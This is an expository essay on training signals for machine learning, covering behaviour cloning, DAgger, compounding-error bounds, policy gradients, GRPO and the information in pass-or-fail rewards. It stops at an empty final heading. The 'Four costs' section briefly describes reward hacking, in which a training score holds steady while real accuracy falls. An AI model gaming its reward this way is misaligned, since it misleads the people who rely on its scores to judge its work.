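# Supervised learning, imitation learning and reinforcement learning: where the training signal comes from, what it costs and what it can teach

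## Three sources of a training signal

Machine learning gets a program to do a task by adjusting it in response to information about the task, instead of having someone write out the steps by hand. This information is called the training signal. In supervised learning, it might be a hospital's old X-rays with their diagnoses. In imitation learning, it might be a recording of how a driving instructor steers. In reinforcement learning, a chess program can learn from only the result of each game it plays. These three kinds of signal differ a good deal in what they cost and in what they can teach.

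Which training signal is available depends on what people can supply. Barto and Dietterich divide tasks this way in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a book chapter from 2004. Most people read handwriting and steer cars with ease but cannot explain how, so they can give examples but not a specification. Hardly anyone can play master-level chess or keep a national power grid running efficiently, but people can still tell a good result from a bad one, so a score suits these tasks better than examples.

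Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually go through several of these kinds of training in turn, so it is hard to tell which one produced a given ability.

### Labels

A supervised learner starts from $N$ recorded examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Here $x_i$ is an input, such as an image, and $y_i$ is its label, the recorded correct answer. The learner is a function $h$ that makes a guess $h(x_i)$, and a loss function $L$ measures how bad the guess is. For categories the loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for quantities it is usually the squared difference. Training searches for the $h$ with the smallest average loss:

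$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, h(x_i)).$$

Neural networks typically output a probability for each possible answer. The usual loss is then $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the recorded answer. At $p = 0.5$ the loss is about 0.7, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 4.6.

The goal is a low loss on inputs not yet recorded, and the average loss over the records is only an estimate of that. A function complicated enough to fit every record, including the errors, may do badly on the next input, which is called overfitting. The records also limit what the learner has information about. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a program that reads the 95 printable ASCII characters. Its training images contain no Greek letters, so its low loss is no evidence of how it would handle one.

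Pretraining, which gives a language model most of its knowledge, is learning from records too. The model goes through a very large body of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The label is the token that comes next in the text, so the records can be very large because nobody has to annotate them. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not usually answer questions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "What is the capital of France?" and may get back a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions often follow one another in the training text.

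### A teacher's actions

Now suppose the learner has to act. Its rule for choosing an action $a$ in each situation $s$ is its policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of the action given the situation, with $\theta$ standing for all the adjustable numbers in the network. A teacher does the task, and the recording of this, a demonstration, yields a set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs of situation and action. The simplest way to learn from them is behaviour cloning:

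$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the recorded pairs. This is the prediction loss with the teacher's action in place of the label.

A language model fits the same mould. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, treat the prompt and the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

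$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on responses written by experts or by a stronger model. It turns a base model into one that responds to prompts.

The formula doesn't show whether a model's outputs affect its later inputs. A wrong diagnosis on one X-ray doesn't change which X-ray comes next, but a wrong turn of the wheel changes the next view of the road, so a cloned driver can end up in places the teacher never visited and its errors can accumulate. The loss also measures how closely the model's output resembles the expert's. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of traces of experts using a search engine, many of which showed the expert finding thin results and searching again. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is a single practitioner's case, but it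 is unsurprising because the formula weights every token equally and the decision to search again takes up very few of them.

### A score

For the remaining signal nobody provides a correct action. A scoring function, or reward, $r(x, y)$ gives a number to an attempt $y$ at a task $x$, where an attempt is one complete try from beginning to end. The aim is the highest expected score:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

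The important detail is under the $\mathbb{E}$. The tasks $x$ still come from a collection, but the attempts $y$ come from the learner itself.

Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone while watching its signal indicator. Each reading measures the signal at the current spot but does not show where the best spot is or even which way to walk, so the person has to try different places, including some that turn out to be worse. A learner may miss a better option if it always repeats its best attempt so far, but it gives up some of its score while it keeps trying new things. Ordinary supervised learning does not involve this trade-off.

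To improve the policy one needs to know how the expected score changes as $\theta$ changes. For a single task the expected score is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is $\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can sum over every possible attempt. But since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the sum is also an average over attempts that the learner would make anyway:

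$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The basic policy-gradient update makes every action in a sampled attempt more likely in proportion to its score. The scoring function doesn't have to be differentiable, so the score can come from a unit test, the result of a game or a person's judgment.

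In practice, practitioners subtract a baseline from each score, usually something close to the average score. This makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for language models, uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task as the baseline. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success scores 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before a rescaling step that GRPO adds. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the learner learns nothing from them. Language-model training often also subtracts a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$ from the objective. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty keeps the policy near $\pi_0$, the model as it was before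 this stage.

### The same sum under each signal

Take the sum 5 + 2 × 3, and a learner with the habit of working from left to right.

A labelled record contains the sum and its answer, 11. Training makes the learner more likely to answer 11 when given that sum. The record does not include the method. With enough sums, the learner may work out the order of operations, or it may settle on some other pattern that fits.

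A demonstration records the teacher's working, such as "2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11". Each token is a target, so the learner gets the method as well as the answer. But it gets no feedback on its own habit of adding before multiplying, because the teacher never does that.

With a score, the learner writes its own working, "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21", and a checker compares 21 with 11 and returns 0. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the same wrong answer to point out that the learner moves away from this attempt without learning whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. Here the arithmetic is correct and the only error was adding first, but the update makes "7 × 3 = 21" less likely along with everything else. (Without a baseline, a score of 0 produces no update at all.) Isolating the error takes many attempts, over which those that begin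 with "2 × 3" tend to score 1. The checker also gives full marks to "5 + 3 = 8, 8 + 3 = 11", which reaches the right answer by a nonsensical route.

### What an overseer can give

A person watching the learner do this sum could help more than the checker. The overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, can pass on a judgement in several ways, which require different things from the overseer.

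- A demonstration is the worked solution above. The overseer must be able to do the task.
- A correction starts from the learner's own working. The overseer strikes out "5 + 2 = 7" and writes "2 × 3 = 6" in its place. This also takes someone who can do the task, and who has the patience to read attempts.
- A comparison puts two attempts side by side, and the overseer picks the better one. Here it is enough to recognise good work, which for an essay or a piece of music is much easier than producing it.
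- A rating gives one attempt a grade, such as 2 out of 5. It demands a consistent standard from one attempt to the next, and from one overseer to the next.

Demonstrations and corrections contain the right action, so a learner can be trained on them directly with the prediction loss. Comparisons and ratings only evaluate what the learner did. Zhao and colleagues similarly sort signals by form into token targets, preferences, rewards, feedback from a checker, feedback on single steps, and targets from a teacher model. They treat who produced the behaviour as a separate question.

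### Why the names overlap

The usual names do not each match one source and one formula. Imitation learning is often just supervised learning on demonstrations, yet some reference works list it as a branch of reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as closely related to behaviour cloning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns human judgements into numerical scores. Developers collect comparisons or ratings of attempts and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would judge an attempt. They then train the policy on that network's scores. Other methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to stored comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and infers the scoring function that would explain them.

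Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can even use the same data. A file of sums with their answers provides labels if the learner trains to predict the answers. If a checker uses the file to mark the learner's own working, the file provides a verifiable reward, a score that an automatic check computes. The two methods have different training objectives and costs.

There is a formal connection as well. Barto and Dietterich note that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reward task by making small losses into large rewards, though they see little reason to, since the new problem is harder. The reverse conversion does not work in general, because a reward gives no indication of which action would have been best. Jiang and colleagues, following earlier work, write the update for supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient. If $y^*$ is the recorded response, then

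$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$ is 1 if the attempt matches the record exactly and 0 otherwise. So cloning is reinforcement learning with a peculiar reward: nothing for any response except the recorded one, and for that one, a reward that grows as the learner's own probability of producing it shrinks.

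Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives reduce to one and that techniques for one may work for the other. The algebra is right, but a practical difference remains because the record gives the learner a response it would otherwise have to search for. If the learner assigns the recorded response a probability of one in a thousand, the reward for producing it is 1,000, and a learner that had to find the response by sampling would need about a thousand attempts to produce it once. For a page of text, the probability is so small that the learner would never find it by sampling.

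### Whose behaviour, and how much feedback

Two distinctions are more useful than the names supervised, imitation and reinforcement learning, and do not correspond to them. The first is who produced the behaviour that the learner trains on. Learning is on-policy if the current learner produced it, and off-policy if it came from a human expert, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the learner whose attempts were stored. Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing this with the distinction between offline and online learning, which usually describes whether the data set is fixed or keeps growing through fresh interaction.

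Off-policy data can contain behaviour that the learner would hardly ever produce itself, while on-policy data contains the learner's own mistakes, which is where it needs help. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess. A novice who studies a grandmaster's games sees excellent moves in positions that novices rarely reach, while a novice who plays without a coach faces the positions that come up in their own games but has only the final result to learn from. The distinction hardly matters for a program that sorts X-rays, since its answers do not affect what it sees next.

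Training signals also differ in how much feedback they give. A dense signal gives feedback on every step, and a sparse signal gives it once, at the end of the attempt. A demonstration of 500 tokens has 500 targets, while a pass-or-fail check gives one number however long the attempt is. Scores can be dense too. A chess program gets 1, 0 or −1 when the game ends, but Barto and Dietterich describe robots that lose a little reward on each step and more for bumping into walls.

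| Signal | Whose behaviour | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Off-policy (human authors) | Dense |
| Demonstrations | Off-policy (the teacher) | Dense |
| Corrections of the learner's attempts | On-policy | Dense if the overseer marks every step |
| Comparisons or ratings of fresh attempts | On-policy | Sparse |
| Comparisons from a stored collection | Off-policy | Sparse |
| Score at the end of an attempt | Usually on-policy | Sparse |
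| Score at every step | Usually on-policy | Dense |
| On-policy distillation (a stronger model grades each token) | On-policy | Dense |

Dense feedback sometimes works better than sparse feedback. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares dense and sparse rewards for teaching one target behaviour to several open models. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B reached a match rate of 10.0% with the sparse reward and 48.8% with the dense one. But the base version of the larger Qwen3-8B stayed at 0% with both, and the base version of Qwen2-7B passed 98% with both. Prior training appears to have mattered more than density for these two models, since one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B reached 100% with either reward, while another stayed at 0%.

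Dense feedback also varies in how informative it is. Most tokens in a piece of reasoning are predictable from what precedes them. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) cites a result in which training only on the minority of tokens where the model was most uncertain beat training on all of them. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using sparse scores to train strong models that can discover better behaviour, and dense grading by a teacher to pass that behaviour on to smaller models. Its experiments cover mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

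### Four costs

Any comparison of these signals has to count human time, computation, access to an environment, and the harm that a wrong signal does.

The most visible requirement is human time, because someone has to write the demonstrations or compare the attempts. Barto and Dietterich say that supplying a chess program with the right move at every step is difficult and tedious, and that the teacher may not know the right move. A scoring function saves that labour during training, but someone has to write it beforehand and, ideally, check that it measures what they meant.

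Training on scores takes more computation than supervised learning. The records for supervised learning already exist when training starts, but a learner that trains on scores must first produce complete attempts to be scored, usually several per task. Verma reports that at scale, generating these attempts is the largest use of computation, ahead of updating the model.

The environment is where the attempts take place, such as a game, a road, a search engine or a computer that runs code. An environment for arithmetic problems costs almost nothing. A failed attempt with a robot aircraft can destroy it, so engineers build simulators, which Barto and Dietterich describe as potentially faster, safer and cheaper than the real environment. Training on a fixed set of records needs no environment.

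The harm from a wrong signal is the hardest to estimate. A wrong label teaches one wrong answer, and a careless demonstrator passes on careless habits. A flawed scoring function can do worse, because the learner searches for whatever scores well, and exploiting the flaw can raise its score. Getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The flaw may not show up in the training figures. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of questions the model answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

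## Theory of copying a teacher: how errors accumulate

A program that classifies X-rays will make mistakes at about the same rate on next month's patients as it did in testing, as long as the patients come from the same population. The argument for this is short, and the theory of imitation learning reuses it.

Suppose the learner has $M$ candidate rules, one of which is always right, and it picks one that fits all $n$ of its records. A bad rule, with an error rate above $\varepsilon$, fits one random record with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $n$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are fewer than $M$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits everything is below $Me^{-\varepsilon n}$. Call this chance $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on new inputs is at most

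$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$, about 18,400 records bring the error rate down to 0.001. (A neural network has far more possible settings than that, but theorists can replace $\log M$ with other measures of flexibility.)

The argument assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the recorded ones. A cloned driver breaks this assumption because its new inputs result from its own steering, not the teacher's. The standard name for this mismatch is covariate shift (*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, 2025).

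More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to copy a human steering a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Adding laps did not reduce the clone's falls, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from its own mistakes. They also cloned a Super Mario Bros. player that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone had no example of what to do when it was right against one, and it often got stuck there.

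### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how many points the clone can lose this way. They considered a task of $H$ decisions, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation. Averaged over the steps, the clone disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the teacher visits.

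Now run the teacher and the clone side by side from the same start. Until their first disagreement they are in identical situations. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the attempt is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $H\varepsilon$. After it, the clone may do everything wrong, but it cannot lose more than $H$ points. If $J(\pi^*)$ is the teacher's expected score and $J(\hat\pi)$ the clone's, then

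$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; H \cdot H\varepsilon \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

For an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 points out of 100. A program that sorted 100 unrelated X-rays at the same error rate would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

The true loss is somewhat smaller even for a clone that never recovers, since a late mistake spoils only a few steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the losses according to when the first mistake happens:

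$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1).$$

With the same numbers, this comes to an average loss of 4.9 points, because roughly one attempt in ten contains a mistake and that attempt loses about half its steps. At 1,000 steps, the same clone loses 368 points on average, whereas a series of unrelated predictions would contain an average of one mistake.

These are worst cases, and a clone that drifts on a wide, empty road may perform almost as well as its teacher. But a low error rate on the demonstrations is no evidence that the clone can recover from drifting, because the demonstrations contain few recoveries.

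### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect the teacher's actions in the situations that the learner gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), goes as follows:

1. Record the teacher doing the task and train a first policy on the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and keep the situations it visits.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in each of them.
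4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train the next policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The teacher can also take the controls for part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the collection with situations that later policies never reach. The authors found that the version without this often worked best. On the kart track, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart hardly ever fell off, and after fifteen it never did.

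DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the teacher can recover from a mistake. Let the learner make one wrong move and then hand control to the teacher for the rest of the attempt. The recovery constant $\mu$ is the most that one such move can cost. To compare the learner with the teacher, start from an attempt in which the teacher does everything, and give the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extra step costs at most $\mu$ times the chance that the learner gets it wrong, so over the whole attempt

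$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mu H \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the *learner* visits. If the learner loses at most two points per wrong turn, then at an error rate of 0.001 it loses at most 0.2 points over 100 steps. On a cliff edge, it can lose all 100 points with one wrong turn, so the bound is 10 again and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

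Comparing 0.2 with 10 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. Its single policy must handle both the situations the teacher reaches and those the learner's mistakes lead to, so its $\varepsilon$ may well be higher. The full theorem also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $\mu H$, even with unlimited attempts in each round.

This method needs a teacher who stays available throughout training and labels whatever situations the learner gets into. In the Mario experiment, the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so producing 5,000 labels a round took only computation. In a driving task, a human teacher has to say how far they would have turned the wheel when they weren't in control of the car. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) cites earlier work on the inconsistencies that such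 after-the-fact labels can introduce. The guarantee covers only how close the learner gets to the teacher, not whether it can do better.

### Is the square unavoidable?

Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses about $H^2\varepsilon$. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example proves that such a policy can exist, but not that a learner with plenty of demonstrations would end up with one.

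So they looked for a limit on every possible method. They proved that for any learner there is a task with $S$ possible situations on which, after $N$ demonstrations, the expected shortfall is at least of order

$$\frac{S H^2}{N}.$$

Cloning achieves this rate when the teacher is deterministic, so no method can beat it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Doubling the horizon quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. The limit holds even if the learner can question the teacher during $N$ attempts of its own, as in DAgger. In a situation that never came up in training, the learner knows neither what the teacher would do nor where each action leads, and in the worst-case tasks a wrong guess hurts performance for the rest of the attempt.

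If the learner knows how the environment responds and the teacher is deterministic, a method by Rajaraman and colleagues achieves a shortfall of at most order $SH^{3/2}/N$ without asking the teacher any questions. A good simulator can therefore help the learner more than the ability to question the teacher.

Four years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Let the total score of an attempt lie between 0 and $R$, and let the deterministic teacher be one of the learner's $M$ candidate policies. Then cloning on $n$ demonstrations with the usual log loss gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

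$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear in the formula at all.

We can see why by applying the counting argument for X-rays to whole attempts instead of single images. A candidate policy that would depart from the teacher somewhere in more than a fraction $\rho$ of attempts agrees with all $n$ complete demonstrations with probability below $(1-\rho)^n$. So, by the same steps as before, the policy the learner picks departs from the teacher in at most a fraction $\log(M/\delta)/n$ of attempts, and it loses at most $R$ points in each of those. This version covers candidates that always choose one definite action. Log loss extends the idea to policies that output probabilities, because the sum of $-\log\pi$ over the steps is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the teacher's whole sequence of actions.

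A clone that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never recovers still loses about 5 points in 100. But a long demonstration provides more chances to detect a faulty policy than a short one, so the same number of demonstrations can lead to a lower error rate per step when they are longer.

### The assumptions that reconcile them

The two results differ in how much the learner can infer about one step from another. Rajaraman and colleagues let the teacher follow a different rule at every step. A learner that sees the right move in some situation at step 3 then learns nothing about the same situation at step 4, and $\log M$ grows in proportion to $H$. If each step is worth up to one point, $R$ also equals $H$, and Foster's formula becomes quadratic in $H$ again. A neural network normally uses the same weights at every step, so its $\log M$ need not grow with $H$.

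The table gives the order of the shortfall after $n$ demonstrations or, for DAgger, $n$ fully labelled attempts. In the last column, $M$ is the number of candidates for one step.

| Method and scoring | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, total score at most $R$ | $R\log M / n$ | $HR\log M / n$ |
| Cloning, up to one point per step | $H\log M / n$ | $H^2\log M / n$ |
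| DAgger | $\mu H\log M / n$ | $\mu H\log M / n$ |

DAgger has a clear advantage in the last column if mistakes are easy to repair. In the middle column it has none unless $\mu$ is very small. Foster and colleagues also proved that, with a shared rule and points on every step, no method can do better than order $H/n$ in general, even when it can query an expert and $\mu = 1$.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, they rescaled the scores to keep the range constant, and the clone's shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly as the horizon grew. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length, apparently because longer strings need a more complex policy.

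However, each clone had the same network architecture as its teacher, which guaranteed that it could represent the teacher's policy. This is the assumption most likely to fail elsewhere. A network that copies a person, or a small model that copies a large one, may have no parameter setting that matches the teacher. If the best it can do is disagree with the teacher on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of steps, basic cloning can lose on the order of $RH\varepsilon_0$ however many demonstrations it gets, so the lost reward can again grow with the horizon $H$.

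The result is also weaker when the teacher varies its actions in the same situation, because the shortfall then shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. If rewards are given at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $H^2$, and letting the learner query the teacher during training cannot remove this worst case.

### Continuous actions

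So far we have counted each action as either right or wrong, which suits a token or a chess move. But a clone will essentially never match a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which $n$ samples determine the teacher's action to within about $1/n$, yet the learner matches it exactly with probability zero. The error rate in the quadratic bound is then 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Foster's result requires the same kind of exact match.

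Small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast. Simchowitz and colleagues construct stable tasks with smooth, deterministic teachers. On these tasks, any learner that produces a similarly simple policy from demonstrations alone can, when its policy runs for $H$ steps, make an error of order $1.05^H$ times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

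The proof uses two environments, each with its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own environment steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't determine from the demonstrations which environment it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the learner would not be imitating the teacher. Any method of copying the teacher closely lets small errors compound in one of the two environments.

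Robot engineers already use some of the methods that can prevent errors from growing exponentially. One is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions and carries them out without taking new observations in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the environment is stable by itself. If it is unstable, no method can always prevent this growth using ordinary demonstrations, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's actions during the demonstrations, which then show how the teacher recovers. The proof still requires that the teacher can keep the system stable.

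Adding noise during the teacher's demonstrations gives much of DAgger's benefit without calling the teacher back. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods with repeated rounds. In a humanoid simulation, DAgger could do worse than plain noise because its poor early policies led to situations that were unhelpful for learning.

### When an expert on call is worth paying for

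Foster's comparison charges for whole attempts. Li and Zhang charge for each label instead, and interaction then looks better. Their algorithm picks one random situation from each of the learner's attempts, asks the teacher for one action and updates the policy at once. With $N$ labels the shortfall is of order $\mu H \log M / N$. Suppose such a label costs $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration. The same money would buy $CN/H$ demonstrations, and Foster's bound for those is of order $RH\log M/(CN)$. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when

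$$C \ll \frac{R}{\mu}.$$

For a 100-point task in which a mistake loses at most 2 points, an interactive label should cost well under 50 times as much as an ordinary one to be worth buying. If a single mistake can lose all 100 points, interaction has no advantage at any realistic price. This guide is rough because it compares two upper bounds and ignores constants. It also assumes the learner's attempts are free, which is reasonable in a simulator but wrong for a real car.

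Li and Zhang tested their method against behavior cloning on four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, with labels priced the same for both. Their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The gain was smaller on the easier tasks.

It often makes sense to combine demonstrations with interactive labels. Li and Zhang describe a walker on a cliff edge, with a safe slope beside it and a rest area that the teacher never enters. Demonstrations teach the walker to stay on the edge, but not how to leave the rest area if it enters by mistake. A walker that starts with only interactive labels keeps falling off the cliff before it sees much of the edge. Demonstrations followed by a few interactive labels solve the task at a fraction of the cost of either alone. Li and Zhang designed the example to show this advantage, but a suitable mix also did best on the robot tasks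 when interactive labels cost twice as much as demonstration labels.

Interaction can also help when the learner is too simple to copy the teacher. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the teacher's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move, which can repair a wrong first one, is easy to learn. A learner trained by cloning has to master the complicated pattern, while one trained with DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the repair.

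Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* A teacher's policy can be hard to represent if the teacher has elaborate habits in choosing between equally good moves, such as which side of a post to pass. The value function, which gives the total score to expect if the teacher takes over after each possible move, may still be simple. They prove that a learner able to represent only the value function can succeed by questioning the teacher along its own attempts, without seeing the score. No method that uses only recorded demonstrations can do this efficiently in general. Their bound on the number of questions grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so it is little use for estimating how many are needed in practice. In small control tasks, though, their algorithm did better than cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was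 much narrower than the teacher's.

Interaction with the teacher also helps when the teacher's answers are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that can access only a corrupted version of the teacher's policy. Learning from recordings then depends exponentially on the horizon, while learning with interaction depends on it polynomially at worst and in some cases not at all. The paper uses this result to justify on-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger for language models.

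A teacher may also have information that the learner never gets. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compares teachers for planning problems, including one with full information about future events. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly with that teacher, which fits the theory, since a learner without the information cannot reproduce the teacher's choices exactly. With a teacher that planned on a single forecast, DAgger more than doubled the training time for a marginal gain.

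## Theory of learning from a score: how much each attempt teaches

A cloned policy performs badly when its own mistakes lead it into situations the teacher never encountered. Training on a score avoids this problem because the learner practises on its own attempts, but it may learn very little from each one.

### Twenty forks in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has 20 forks. At each fork the learner goes left or right, and exactly one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible routes leads to the exit.

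A teacher who knows the route can show it to the learner by walking it once. An overseer who can judge single steps needs to make about 20 judgements, because if left is wrong at a fork then right must be correct. With only a pass-or-fail score at the end, a learner that guesses at random needs about a million attempts on average to get out once. Remembering every failed route and never repeating one would halve that number, but ordinary policy-gradient methods keep no such list. Other methods choose attempts partly for what the learner will find out. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) analyses what information such a learner should seek, how to seek it and what to retain.

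Depending on the task, a million attempts could take 17 minutes, at a millisecond each, or 120 years, at an hour each. The advantage is that nobody has to know the route, as long as someone or something can recognise the exit. The million figure assumes a learner that chooses directions at random. One that already picks the correct direction 90% of the time gets out about once in eight attempts, which is why developers pretrain a language model before they train it on scores.

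### Bits in a pass or a fail

In information theory, an outcome that the learner expected with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so surprising outcomes carry more. The teacher's route was one of $2^{20}$ equally likely routes, so it carries 20 bits, while each of the overseer's judgements carries 1 bit.

For a pass-or-fail score, take the average over the two outcomes. If the learner succeeds with probability $p$, the score carries

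$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per attempt. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At low success rates a pass would be very informative but hardly ever happens, and a fail is what the learner expected anyway.

| Success rate | Bits in a pass-or-fail score | Bits in being shown the right answer | Chance of a success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | almost 100% |
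| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 17 | 0.06% |

The third column assumes a question with a single right answer. It rises as the second column falls, so a learner that is bad at a task gains the most from being shown the answer and the least from being scored. In the corridor, a random attempt yields 0.00002 bits on average, but the learner needs 20 bits.

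How long the learner stays in the lower rows matters. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, as the scaling trends of language models roughly suggest, a learner that starts at 1 in 100,000 spends four fifths of its training getting to 10%. During that time it gets less than half a bit per attempt. This is a strong argument against training a language model on scores from scratch, but it has less force once pretraining has raised the success rate to a few per cent.

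The formula is symmetric, so a learner that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Training on scores is therefore slow again when developers want to make a mostly reliable system very reliable.

### Groups of attempts with the same score

The last column of the table matters because GRPO, as described earlier, makes no update when every attempt in a group fails. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that 64 attempts include at least one success is

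$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47,$$

so more than half of such groups teach the learner nothing. With attempts of 20,000 tokens, each wasted group has cost 1.3 million tokens. A failed attempt does rule something out, as the corridor shows, but GRPO makes no use of it.

A group in which every attempt succeeds produces no update either, even if the learner's solutions could still be better. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a pass-or-fail score has no single best policy. A learner gets full marks whether it always gives the same right answer or gives a hundred different right answers. In theory, a KL penalty breaks the tie. As the penalty weakens, the best policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its right answers unchanged.

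A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and training can then favor accuracy over keeping the ideal proportions. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five possible answers are right. One policy stays close to the ideal proportions and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is right 98% of the time. With a weak enough penalty, the second policy gets the better overall result.

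### Ord's estimate for long tasks

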